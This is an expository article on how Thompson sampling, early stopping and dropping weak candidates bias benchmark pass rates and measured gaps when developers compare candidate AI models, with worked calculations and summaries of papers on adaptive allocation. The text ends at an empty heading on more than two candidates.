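# Thompson sampling for comparing candidate AI models: how adaptive allocation and early dropping bias the final comparison

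## How a test budget is shifted between candidate models

A developer of AI models often ends a round of training with several candidate versions and has to choose one to release. It compares them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items such as exam questions, software bugs to repair or research tasks on the web. Ideally, every candidate would attempt every item more than once, because a model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the budget is too small for that, the developer has to limit the attempts, but it does not have to decide in advance how to divide them among the candidates. As results come in, it can shift attempts towards the candidates that are doing well. Thompson sampling is the oldest rule for doing this.

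Medical researchers have allocated patients to treatments in the same way, and biostatisticians have argued for decades about the biased estimates and overly narrow error margins that can result. Those problems also matter for AI models if the final scores are used to help decide whether to release a model.

### What the attempts cost

Most available cost figures are for 2025 models. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026), which introduces a testing method called PULSE, cites up to $2,829 to run one model on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an AI assistant has to answer with web searches and other tools. It also cites roughly $40,000 to compare nine models on nine benchmarks.

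*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the $2,829 as the cost of the most expensive GAIA run in a data set where the median run cost $140. That figure leaves out the discount for caching (reusing text that the provider has already processed). The run used o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and got 28.5% of the questions right, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent the $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, generally one per item (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per item would cost about $320,000.

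Testing the newest models is still expensive. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, put the cost of running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, at about $2,200, more than for any other model it had evaluated. Cutting each attempt short would save money but distort the scores. *More compute, more capability*, which describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents solved about 8% of one set of hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Evaluators therefore need to save money by running fewer attempts.

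Suppose a developer has four candidates and a benchmark of 300 items, and each attempt costs $3.76, the cost per task that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting. A developer running its own models pays for computing instead of the list price, but the calculation works the same way. Testing all four candidates once on every item takes 1,200 attempts and costs about $4,500. A budget of $1,500 covers about 400 attempts.

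The statistical literature on this problem takes its terms from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each candidate is an arm, and each test run, meaning one scored attempt by one candidate on one item, is a pull. The allocation is the rule that decides which candidate gets the next test run.

Equal allocation gives each of the four candidates 100 runs. If two of them both pass about 70% of the time, the measured difference between them has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Suppose the other two are plainly worse. If they had received only 20 runs each, the two contenders could have had 180 each, and the margin would have shrunk to between 9 and 10 points. But the developer does not know at the outset which two are weak, so an adaptive rule has to identify them during testing, from the same results that are later used for the comparison.

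### Thompson sampling for pass/fail scores

Each candidate has a true pass rate, the share of runs it would pass if testing continued forever. This rate is unknown, so Thompson sampling uses a probability distribution, called the posterior, to represent what the results so far imply about it. For pass/fail scores, the Beta distribution is convenient because updating it only requires counting passes and failures. It has two parameters and covers the range from 0 to 1. Before any testing, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), a uniform prior that treats every pass rate as equally plausible. After s passes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Its height at a pass rate p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f, and the curve gets narrower as runs accumulate.

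The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Draw one random number from each candidate's current posterior.
2. Give the next test run to the candidate with the highest draw.
3. Score the run. A pass adds 1 to the first parameter of that candidate's posterior, and a failure adds 1 to the second.
4. Go back to the first step, until the budget is gone.

A candidate's chance of having the highest draw, and therefore of getting the next run, equals the current posterior probability that it is the best. Nobody has to calculate that probability to allocate the runs.

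Suppose model A has passed 14 of 20 items (70%) and model B 11 of 20 (55%). With uniform priors, A's posterior is Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 0.68, and B's is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55. After only 20 runs each, the posteriors are wide and overlap considerably, so the probability that A is the better model is about 0.83. Thompson sampling therefore gives the next run to A with probability 0.83 and to B with probability 0.17. Equal allocation would give each model a probability of 0.5, and always testing the current leader would exclude B for as long as A led.

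If the run goes to A and A passes, its posterior becomes Beta(16, 7) and the probability that it is the better model rises to about 0.86. If A fails, the posterior is Beta(15, 8) and the probability falls to about 0.77. A single result moves the probability by several points at this stage, so early luck strongly influences where the budget goes. A candidate that starts badly by chance gets few further runs to recover, which is the main reason raw pass rates under such rules tend to be too low.

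In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same Beta update to one language model at a time. They treat each prompt as an arm and use Thompson sampling to choose the prompt whose next answer should reduce their uncertainty most. Treating candidate models as the arms is closer to the rule's original purpose, since William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments while results were still arriving. Clinical statisticians call this family of methods response-adaptive randomisation (RAR). In *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) observe that RAR remains rare in trials, although Thompson's version is very popular in machine learning.

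The Beta model simplifies by treating each run as an independent draw from an endless supply of items. A real benchmark is finite, and in PULSE a candidate never attempts the same item twice, so a candidate that was given easy items early has harder ones left. Tolochinsky and colleagues define a model's true pass rate as its average over the whole benchmark, which the developer would know exactly if it could run the model on every item.

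### Errors over many repetitions

The bias of a testing procedure is the average difference between its estimate and the true value over many imagined repetitions of the whole procedure. Each repetition has the same candidates with the same true pass rates, but the test results and the allocation vary by chance. If a model's true pass rate is 70% and its estimates average 68%, the bias is minus 2 points. A single estimate of 68% would not be evidence of bias, since any one estimate is off by some amount.

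A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, such as 61% to 79% for a model that passed 70 of 100 runs. Its coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If its coverage is only 85%, the stated margin of error is too small, and a reader can't detect this from a single result. A type I error is a false alarm in which the developer declares one of two equally good candidates better. Robertson and colleagues note that trials meant to confirm that a treatment works usually limit the rate of such errors to 5% or 2.5%.

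Textbook formulas for confidence intervals and tests assume that the number of runs is fixed in advance. Under Thompson sampling, the number of runs a candidate gets depends on its own results, so the usual intervals can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

Kher and colleagues point out that the Bayesian posterior remains valid when the allocation depends on the data, because the update uses only the passes and failures, not the reason for each run. The posterior is therefore a sensible summary of belief for anyone who accepts the prior and the model. However, its 95% intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true pass rate in 95% of repetitions for a given set of candidates. A developer that wants to know how often its testing procedure would mislead it needs to know how the intervals perform over those repetitions.

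### Dropping, stopping and choosing

Besides shifting the odds between candidates, a developer can use results to guide dropping, stopping and choosing. Dropping means ending the testing of one candidate while the others continue, for instance when model D has passed 5 of its first 30 items. Stopping means ending the whole comparison at a point that depends on the results, such as when the probability that A is the best reaches 95%. Choosing means using the results to decide which candidate's score to report or act on. A developer may do all of these in the same comparison, but they cause separate errors. Robertson and colleagues also treat early stopping as a distinct kind of adaptation and set it aside when they assess response-adaptive randomization (RAR).

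Picking the candidate with the highest score overstates its pass rate on average, even when nothing else in the test is adaptive, and no improvement in the allocation rule removes this bias. If four candidates each have a true pass rate of 70% and get 100 runs each, the highest of the four scores will average nearly 75%, because the developer is picking whichever candidate was luckiest.

### What the allocation is trying to achieve

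Thompson's rule was developed for a setting in which the outcome of every trial matters in itself. Success there is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost by giving runs to candidates other than the best. If A's true pass rate is 0.70 and B's is 0.55, each run on B loses 0.15 of a pass on average, so 100 runs lose 15. If A and B were medical treatments and a pass were a recovery, giving B to 100 patients would mean 15 fewer recoveries on average. Avoiding such losses is a serious ethical argument for adaptive allocation in medicine.

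The ethical reason for shifting patients toward the better treatment in a clinical trial mostly disappears when test items take the place of patients. A failed benchmark question harms nobody, and a run on a poor model costs money whether it passes or fails. The developer wants to identify the best candidate with few test runs, a task called best-arm identification. Tolochinsky and colleagues set this goal for PULSE, which aims to maximise, within a fixed budget, the probability that the model named at the end has the highest true pass rate.

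The aims of keeping regret low and identifying the best model conflict as a test goes on. Once one model looks better, keeping regret low means sending fewer and fewer runs to the runner-up, but finding out whether the leader really is better requires runs on both. Plain Thompson sampling is therefore somewhat poorly suited to best-arm identification, though it is still useful early on for moving runs away from hopeless candidates. Neither aim requires an accurate score, so a procedure can identify the right model nearly every time and still report the wrong pass rate for it.

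### Three questions behind a release decision

Someone deciding on a release may want to know which candidate is best, how good it is, and how much better it is than the alternative. How good it is matters if, for example, the developer has committed to a minimum pass rate on a safety test. The alternative could be a cheaper candidate or the model already in service, and the decision can depend on the size of the gap. The Decoder reported that running Claude Fable 5 through all of Artificial Analysis's index cost $9,940, against $4,970 for its predecessor Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher. To judge whether Fable 5 is worth twice the money, a buyer needs to know how far ahead it was as well as that it came first.

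Adaptive testing can be good for finding the best model but poor for measuring the candidates' performance. Rankings are also easier to get than scores when evaluators save money by testing every model on fewer items. Ndzomga tried this on eight benchmarks for AI agents. The best reduced sets largely preserved the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 against the full benchmark. They predicted the actual scores much less dependably, explaining about 90% of the variation between agents under the mildest test and 65% for agents built on software frameworks that were not used to select the items. The study did not use adaptive allocation, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that a test can rank models much more accurately than it predicts their scores.

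Splitting runs unevenly can make the measured gap between two models less precise. Suppose models A and B have true pass rates of 70% and 55% and share 200 runs. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of the chance error) is 6.8 percentage points. With 180 runs on A and 20 on B, a split that Thompson sampling could easily produce, it is 11.6 points. The uneven split measures A's pass rate more precisely, but the true gap of 15 points is only slightly larger than the standard error. This calculation assumes that the developer fixed the split beforehand, so it leaves out the bias that arises when the results themselves decide the split.

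## Proofs about the direction of the bias

When test results decide how many runs each model gets, the measured pass rates are usually too high or too low on average, and statisticians have proved which for many allocation rules. Giving more runs to models that are doing well lowers every model's measured rate on average. Stopping the test because a model looks good, or reporting whichever model looks best, raises that model's measured rate on average. A real comparison often involves all of these, so the direction of the final error depends on which effect is stronger.

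### A formula for the bias

If candidate A, with true pass rate μ, passes S of its N runs during the test, its measured pass rate is m = S/N. N is constant under equal allocation, but under an adaptive rule it depends on A's own results and varies from one repetition of the test to the next.

The derivation starts with a single run. The rule picks the candidate before anyone knows the result, and if it picks A, then A passes with probability μ whatever happened earlier. The run therefore adds 1 to N and, on average, μ to S, which leaves the average of S − μN unchanged. A run that goes to another candidate changes neither N nor S. Since S − μN starts at zero, its average is still zero at the end of the test:

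E(S) = μ × E(N)

Here E means the average over many repetitions. Abraham Wald proved this identity for a single stream of results, and *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) extends it to any number of candidates and to tests whose stopping time depends on the results. The extended result assumes that the decision to stop uses only results already in hand and that A's average number of runs is finite.

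The rest is algebra.

1. Since m = S/N, the number of passes is S = mN, and the identity becomes E(mN) = μE(N).
2. The covariance of N and m, which is positive when the two tend to be high together, is by definition Cov(N, m) = E(mN) − E(m)E(N).
3. Replacing E(mN) with μE(N) gives Cov(N, m) = μE(N) − E(m)E(N) = −(E(m) − μ) × E(N).
4. The term E(m) − μ is the bias, so dividing both sides by −E(N) gives the result:

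bias = −Cov(N, m) / E(N)

Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, had already derived a similar formula for trials with a fixed end. They studied treatments that either work or fail, and found that the bias from adaptive randomisation is small and, under mild assumptions, can only be negative.

If A tends to end up with more runs when its measured rate is high, the covariance in the formula is positive and the bias is negative. The identity E(S) = μE(N) also shows where the error comes from. If a developer repeated the whole test thousands of times and divided A's total passes by its total runs, the result would be the right pass rate. Averaging the measured rates gives a different answer, because a rate based on 5 runs then counts as much as a rate based on 300. A developer who runs the comparison once has only one measured rate, which may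 be based on very few runs.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two models, A and B, each get one run. The third and last run goes to the model with the higher measured pass rate, or to A if they tie. If both true pass rates are 0.5, the four possible results of the first two runs are equally likely.

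| First two runs | Third run goes to | A's measured rate, on average | B's measured rate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| A passes, B fails | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| A fails, B passes | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both fail | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In the first row, A has one pass and then an even chance of a second, so its final rate is either 1 or 0.5, which averages to 0.75. Both models' final rates average 0.4375 overall, a bias of −0.0625, or about 6 percentage points. The covariance formula gives the same number. A averages 0.875 passes and 1.75 runs, a ratio of exactly 0.5, and the covariance between its run count and its measured rate is 0.109. Dividing that covariance by 1.75 and changing the sign gives −0.0625.

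If A passes its first run, it always gets a second, which tends to bring its rate down from 1 towards 0.5. If A fails its first run, it gets a second only when B has failed too. Otherwise its rate stays at 0. Later runs can therefore correct A's bad luck only half as often as its good luck.

For other pass rates a and b, the bias is −½a(1 − a)b for A and −½b(1 − b)(1 − a) for B. If A's true rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A's measured rate is 3.6 points too low on average and B's only 0.8 points. The better model can therefore have the more distorted score. (The paper's text has this comparison the wrong way round for models with high pass rates, but its formulas are correct.)

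Nie and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under any allocation rule with two properties. The first, which they call Exploit, is that if the rule would give candidate A the next run, it would still do so if A's average were higher and everything else, including A's number of runs, were the same. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, is that when A does not get the next run, A's results do not affect which other candidate does. Under these conditions, at any end point fixed in advance, each candidate's measured rate is on average at or below its true rate. The two are equal on average only if the candidate's number of runs does not depend on its own results.

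The proof holds the other candidates' results and all the rule's random choices fixed and lets only A's results vary. This works because, under Independence of Irrelevant Options, A's results can delay the other candidates' runs but cannot change their order. The proof then compares two histories for A that are identical until one run, which passes in one history and fails in the other. Under Exploit, the history with the pass gets at least as many further runs. Further runs average μ, so they pull a high measured rate down and a low one up. If the history with the pass gets more runs, either a high rate is pulled down too much or a low rate is pulled up too little, and equalizing the numbers would raise A's average measured rate. That average is therefore highest when the numbers are equal, in which case it is unbiased, and any other arrangement puts it below μ.

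Thompson sampling has the Exploit property because changing a failure in a model's record to a pass shifts the model's posterior upward, so the same random numbers produce a higher draw. With two candidates, no other condition is needed, because only one other model could get the run.

With three or more candidates, Thompson sampling fits the proof's conditions less closely than the papers suggest. Nie and colleagues count the second condition as satisfied because each model's draw depends only on its own record. But if A's record is strong enough, only a model with very few runs, and therefore a wide posterior, has much chance of drawing a higher number. A's results then affect which of the other models gets a run when A does not. The averages are probably still biased low. Shin and colleagues simulated three candidates with normally distributed scores, with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard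 deviation of 1. They gave each candidate one run, let the allocation rule assign the rest up to a total of 200, and repeated the test 10,000 times. All three averages were too low under Thompson sampling and two other common rules.

Although the scores are too low on average, many individual scores are not. Nie and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on five candidates for 100 runs and repeated this test 10,000 times. At least three of the five averages were below their true values in 67% of the tests, compared with the 50% that symmetric errors would give. All five were too low in only 7%. A developer therefore cannot correct the scores simply by adding a few points to each.

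### Stopping and choosing push scores up

Shin and colleagues call the title of the 2018 paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". They accept the theorem, but it applies to a candidate picked in advance and a test of fixed length. A practitioner who has heard that adaptive data have negative bias may assume the winner's score is an underestimate when it is too high. Nie and colleagues acknowledge in their closing section that the leading candidate's average is probably too high in any given test, and explain that this is compatible with their theorem because different candidates lead in different repetitions. The two groups mainly disagree about what users of adaptive data should be warned about.

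The 2019 paper separates the effects of allocation, stopping and choosing by imagining a table that someone filled in before the test. Each candidate has a column, and the entries in it are the results of its first run, its second run and so on, including runs that the test may never reach. Take one entry in A's column, change it from a failure to a pass, and leave everything else alone. Shin and colleagues then define three kinds of "optimistic" rule:

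- Sampling (their word for allocation) is optimistic if the change never reduces the number of runs A has had by any given time.
- Stopping is optimistic if the change never makes the test last longer.
- Choosing is optimistic if the change never costs A its place as the chosen candidate.

The main result, Theorem 7, concerns each candidate's ratio I/N, where I is 1 if the developer chooses that candidate and 0 otherwise, and N is the candidate's number of runs at the end. If no candidate's ratio can rise when its results improve, the chosen candidate's measured rate is on average too low or exactly right. If no candidate's ratio can fall when its results improve, the measured rate is on average too high or exactly right. The theorem requires at least one run for every candidate that could be chosen, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

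The ratio matters because a measured rate is a sum in which each result has weight 1/N. Under optimistic sampling, a pass tends to increase N, so passes tend to appear in longer records and get less weight than failures. Under optimistic stopping, a pass brings the end nearer and tends to reduce N, so passes tend to get more weight. Optimistic choosing does not change N, but a pass makes a record more likely to be chosen. If the developer uses only one of the three, the measured rate is therefore biased down by sampling and up by stopping or choosing.

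In one of the paper's examples, the bias comes only from the stopping rule. A developer alternates between models A and B and ends the test as soon as A passes. Suppose A's true pass rate is 0.5. Half the time it passes on its first run and scores 100%, a quarter of the time it passes on its second run and scores 50%, and so on. For a true pass rate μ, A's average score is μ × ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ), which is about 69% when μ is 0.5. That is 19 percentage points too high, even though the developer allocates runs evenly. High scores go with short tests, so the covariance in the formula is negative and the bias is positive.

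A statistical test that properly controls its false-alarm rate can also exaggerate the gap between two models, though less dramatically. Shin and colleagues simulated a sequential test of whether candidate 1 is better than candidate 2. The candidates take turns, and the test ends as soon as candidate 1's lead passes a boundary designed to keep false alarms below 10%, or after 200 runs if it never does. In 10,000 repetitions, candidate 1's average was too high and candidate 2's too low, both when the two were truly equal and when candidate 1 was better by a full standard deviation. The bias was smaller when they were equal, because those tests usually ran longer.

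Choosing a model, by itself, also pushes the chosen model's score up, as in the earlier example of four equal models. The definition of optimistic choosing includes both picking the top-scoring model and picking at random with better odds for higher-scoring models.

When a developer combines adaptive allocation with stopping and choosing, their effects on the bias compete, and the theorem does not always determine its direction. Shin and colleagues determined the direction for lil'UCB, a rule for best-arm identification. The rule gives each run to the candidate with the highest measured average plus an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as that candidate gets more runs. The test ends when one candidate has had more than a set multiple of all the other candidates' runs combined, and the rule names that candidate the best.

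Suppose one of the winner's results had been better. The winner would have collected runs faster, so the test would have ended no later, with the same winner and no more runs for it. The ratio I/N can therefore only stay the same or go up, and the reported winner's average is too high over many repetitions, whatever the score distributions and the rule's settings. The allocation alone would have pulled the average down, but the stopping and choosing outweigh it. In simulations with three candidates, whose true means were g, 0 and −g, the overestimate was larger at g = 3 and g = 5 than at g = 1, because tests with larger gaps end sooner and leave fewer runs to average out the luck.

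### What a reader of the final table should expect

A claim such as "A's measured rate is too low on average" describes the marginal bias, which is the average error over all repetitions of the test, whether A wins or loses. Someone reading a finished comparison already knows who won, so the relevant figure is the conditional bias, which is the average error over only the repetitions that end the same way.

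The bias in each model's measured rate and the bias in the winner's measured rate can have opposite signs, as the three-run example shows. Suppose both true rates are 0.5 and the developer picks whichever model got two runs as the winner. From the table, the winner's measured rate averages 0.625 and the loser's 0.25. Each model considered separately still scores about 6 points too low on average. But the winner scores 12.5 points too high on average and the loser 25 points too low, so two identical models appear to be 37.5 points apart.

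*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) extends the earlier theorem by replacing "the developer chooses A" with any event that is known when the test ends, such as "A loses" or "the test reaches its time limit". The ratio is now 1/N if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If better results for A can never raise this ratio, A's average is too low, or exactly right, across the repetitions in which the event happens.

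One of their examples is a company testing several prototypes of an online service. It declares a prototype promising if its average revenue crosses an upper boundary during the test, and otherwise sets it aside. Averaged over all repetitions of the test, the measured revenue is too high. Among rejected prototypes, however, it is too low on average, because the company rejects a prototype only if it never had a lucky enough streak to cross the boundary. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the overall bias that rejected prototypes are even worse than they look.

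If a test of two candidates has a stopping boundary on each side, the measured gap is biased in favor of the chosen candidate. This holds even when the choice is wrong, so the lead of a worse model that wins by luck is also overstated. Similarly, under lil'UCB the winner's average is too high and the losers' averages are too low.

The paper's result on sequential halving is the closest to the case of a developer who drops weak models. Sequential halving divides a fixed budget of runs into rounds. Each round gives every remaining candidate the same number of runs and then drops the half with the lower averages. With four models and 400 runs, each model gets 50 runs in the first round, and the two survivors get another 100 each. Shin and colleagues prove that every candidate's average is biased low over all repetitions of the experiment. It is also biased low among the repetitions in which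 the candidate loses, but biased high among those in which it wins. Both of these conditional biases exaggerate the winner's measured lead over a dropped model.

Suppose a developer compares two models using Thompson sampling with a fixed budget and names the one that got more runs the winner. The theorem then gives the direction of the bias for the loser but not for the winner. If the loser had done better on some item, it would have had more runs and might not have lost. Both changes lower the ratio, so the loser's measured rate is biased downward. If the winner had done better, it would have been more certain to win but would also have had more runs, and these changes move the ratio in opposite directions. The three-run example, in which the winner's score was too high, shows that the upward bias from choosing the winner can outweigh the downward bias from the allocation, but not that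 it always does.

### Thompson-type rules for finding the best model

Top-two Thompson sampling suits best-arm identification better than plain Thompson sampling because it tests the leader's rivals more often. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes the rule as repeating Thompson draws until two different candidates have ranked first, a leader and a challenger, and then flipping a biased coin to decide which of them gets the run. Daniel Russo, who proposed the method, suggested that a fair coin already works well.

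The 2019 paper by Shin and colleagues left open whether two best-arm rules, top-two Thompson sampling and Track-and-Stop, also overestimate their reported winners. The question still seems to be open in late 2026. The 2020 result covers sequential halving, another best-arm rule, which is not based on Thompson sampling.

Shin and colleagues give a good informal reason to expect an overestimate of the winner's score. They argue that under any reasonable and efficient rule, better results for the winner would leave it the winner and let the test finish with fewer runs on it, which is the condition for an upward bias. This is probably hard to prove for top-two sampling because a candidate's results affect which other model it faces as leader or challenger, while the proof for lil'UCB relies on the order of the other candidates' runs staying the same. Until someone finds a proof, a developer using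 top-two sampling with a results-based stopping rule should assume that the winner's score is too high, and can check by simulating the procedure.

### How large the bias can be

Nie and colleagues measured the size of the bias for Thompson sampling with two candidates whose true means were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The bias was −0.19 standard deviations after 24 runs in total and −0.17 after 32. For models that pass about 70% of the time, a bias of −0.19 standard deviations would be roughly −9 percentage points. With five candidates, the bias was −0.23 standard deviations after 60 runs and −0.11 after 80. Nie and colleagues chose these very short tests because the bias is usually largest early on. They also propose a statistical correction that removes most of it.

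The bias also depends on how close the competition is, and is largest when a few unlucky results are enough to send the next runs to a rival. A candidate that is far behind will get few runs whatever its next results are, so luck affects its run count less. In simulations of lil'UCB, Nie and colleagues found that the bias of the best candidate soon faded, while weaker candidates could remain underestimated for a long time.

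*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) shows how fast the bias shrinks in long tests, for allocation rules that meet its conditions. Measured in standard errors, the bias of every candidate except a single clear best one shrinks only as fast as 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of runs. Going from 1,000 runs to a million would reduce it by about 29%. If two or more models are tied for best, their bias shrinks just as slowly. This is a problem for developers, because successive versions of the same model are often nearly equal.

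*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives a limit on the bias for any allocation and stopping rule. The limit depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/N, where N is the number of runs a model gets. Suppose a model gets 20 runs in half of all repetitions and 180 in the other half. It averages 100 runs, but its effective sample size is only 36, because averaging 1/N gives more weight to small run counts. For a candidate picked in advance, the bias is at most the standard error at the effective sample size, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. One stopping rule in the paper has a bias of exactly one such standard error, so no general limit could be much tighter.

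The paper also describes a source of bias it calls rewinding, which means reporting the score as of an earlier point in the test. A developer does this when quoting a model's best running average.

A larger budget does not always correct a candidate's measured average. Shin and colleagues give an example in which all later runs go to the second candidate if the first candidate's first result is extreme, and to the first candidate otherwise. The first candidate's average number of runs grows without limit as the test gets longer, but its measured average does not settle on the true value, because in a fixed share of repetitions it rests on that one extreme result. Permanently dropping a model after a bad start has the same effect, since no later run can correct its low score.

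## A calculation of what dropping a model does

The three-run example is the smallest case of a design that medical statisticians call drop-the-losers. In its simplest form, every treatment gets the same number of patients in a first stage. The treatment with the best average goes on to a second stage, and the trial drops the others. In *Two stage conditionally unbiased estimators of the selected mean*, Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989) looked for ways to estimate the true average of the treatment that such a rule picks. Sampson and Sill (2005) studied a version with several treatments and a control in *Drop-the-Losers Design*. Sill and Sampson (2009) covered success-or-failure outcomes, the case closest to pass/fail test items, in *Drop-the-losers design*.

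The size of the errors is fairly easy to calculate when there is only one decision in the middle. The figures in this section are original calculations, except those attributed to a named paper.

### Two equal models

Suppose models A and B each truly pass 50% of items. Each gets 100 independent runs, and the developer drops the one with the lower score, tossing a coin if they tie. The remaining model then gets 300 more runs, for a total of 500 across both models.

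The calculation below uses n = 100 runs per model in the first stage and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of a single run at a 50% pass rate.

1. Each first-stage score has a standard error of σ/√n, or 5 percentage points.
2. The difference between the two scores averages zero and has a standard deviation of s = σ√(2/n), or 7.1 points.
3. The leader's lead is the size of this difference, ignoring its sign. For a normal distribution centred on zero, that averages s√(2/π) = 2σ/√(πn), or 5.6 points.
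4. The two scores still average 50% between them, because calling one of them the leader changes neither. The leader is therefore too high by half the lead and the other model too low by the same amount, which is σ/√(πn), or 2.8 points.

The normal curve only approximates the distribution of pass/fail scores, but it is accurate here. The exact binomial calculation gives an average lead of 5.63 points, compared with 5.64 from the normal curve.

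The dropped model gets no more runs, so its score stays at 47.2% on average, with the same error as before. The leader's 300 new runs average 50%, since the developer chose the leader before seeing them. Pooling them with its first 100 runs brings its average score to 50.7% and removes three quarters of its error.

These numbers agree with the covariance identity. A model named in advance, say A, leads half the time, and its score after 400 runs is then 0.7 points too high. The other half of the time, its score after 100 runs is 2.8 points too low. Its average bias is therefore −1.1 points. A's run count averages 250, and the covariance between that count and its score in points is about 265. Dividing 265 by 250 and changing the sign, as the identity requires, also gives −1.1.

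### Four ways to report the gap

The true gap between A and B is zero. The gap that the developer reports depends on which runs go into it.

| Leader's score from | Dropped model's score from | Average reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 runs | First 100 runs | 5.6 points |
| All 400 runs | First 100 runs | 3.5 points |
| 300 new runs | First 100 runs | 2.8 points |
| 300 new runs | New runs | 0 |

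The comparison in the third row is still biased, even though the leader is scored on new items, because the dropped model's score comes from the runs that got it dropped. The average gap is zero only when both models get new runs, and those cost money that dropping was supposed to save.

Most of the error in the leader's score is ordinary noise. Masihuddin and Misra (2022), in *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two Stage Drop-the-Losers Design*, analyze this set-up for two treatments with normally distributed outcomes. They prove that the pooled average of the selected treatment has a mean squared error of σ² divided by its total number of runs, whatever the true gap. A treatment picked in advance and given as many runs would have the same error. In the example, the leader's typical error is 2.5 points, of which the bias of 0.7 is a small part. The dropped model's typical error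 is 5 points, and its bias is 2.8.

The medical literature has concentrated on the selected treatment. Graf, Gutjahr and Brannath (2015), in *Precision of maximum likelihood estimation in adaptive designs*, assume that nobody is interested in the effect of an unselected treatment once the trial is over, and they measure the selected one against a control group. This makes sense for a drug trial. But a developer deciding whether a new model justifies its higher price may well want to compare it with the cheaper candidate that was dropped, and the dropped candidate's score has the larger bias. If the developer instead compares the new model with the model already in service, and that model gets a fixed number of runs regardless of the results, its score is unbiased and the new model's lead is overstated by only 0.7 points.

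Picking the higher-scoring model as the winner can exaggerate the gap as much as dropping does. If the developer had given A and B 250 runs each and subtracted the lower score from the higher, the average gap would have been 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 with dropping. Unlike dropping, equal allocation splits the error evenly, so on average the higher score is 1.8 points too high and the lower score is 1.8 points too low. Dropping can produce a larger gap if the developer chooses again at the end and picks the dropped model whenever its score is above the leader's pooled score. The average gap between winner and loser is then 4.5 points.

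A standard two-sided significance test on the pooled scores at the 5% level still raises a false alarm in 5% of repetitions, even though it treats the final run counts as fixed in advance. Nearly all of these false alarms favour the leader, so a developer who tests only whether the leader beats the dropped model, at a one-sided 5% level, gets a false alarm rate of almost 10%.

Dropping a model earlier widens the reported gap. If the developer runs each model 25 times, drops one, and gives the leader the other 450 runs, the leader's pooled score is only 0.3 points too high. But the dropped model's score is 5.6 points too low, and the reported gap averages 5.9 points. A developer who looks only at the leader's score would conclude that early dropping had reduced the bias.

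### When one model is better

If the true pass rates differ by δ and both are still near 50%, the first-stage difference, better model minus worse, is centred on δ. Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. The better model leads with probability Φ(δ/s).

If it does lead, the difference was positive, and the average of a normal variable over its positive values alone is δ + s·φ(δ/s)/Φ(δ/s). The second term is the exaggeration. With normal scores and equal run counts, half of it belongs to each model, so the first-stage error is

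½ · s · φ(δ/s) / Φ(δ/s)

upwards for the leader and downwards for the dropped model. At δ = 0, this reduces to σ/√(πn), as before. If the worse model leads by luck, Φ(δ/s) in the denominator becomes 1 − Φ(δ/s), which is smaller, so the error is larger. In the example, the pooled gap is overstated by 1.25 times the first-stage error, because the leader keeps a quarter of its error and the dropped model keeps all of it.

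| True gap | Chance that the better model leads | Pooled gap overstated by, if it leads | Pooled gap overstated by, if the worse model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 points | 76% | 1.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 points | 92% | 0.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 15 points | 98% | 0.2 points | 11.0 points |

With a true gap of 10 points, the developer usually keeps the right model and overstates its lead by less than a point. In the other 8% of repetitions, it drops the better model. The model it kept is truly 10 points worse, but after the second stage it is on average only 1.8 points behind the dropped model's frozen score, which is well within the noise. With a true gap of 5 points, a worse model kept by mistake would still be 0.7 points ahead on average after its 300 new runs.

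The leader's first-stage error, averaged over right and wrong choices, is s·φ(δ/s). This is 2.8 points for equal models and 1.0 point at a gap of 10 points. Masihuddin and Misra derive the exact error distribution for the pooled score, which leads to the same formula multiplied by the fraction of the leader's runs that came from the first stage.

The bias is thus largest when the choice between models matters least. If two models are equally good, the developer can release either, and the only mistake is to believe that one is several points better. That mistake becomes expensive if the developer acts on it, for example by choosing the apparently better model even though it costs twice as much to run.

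### More than two candidates

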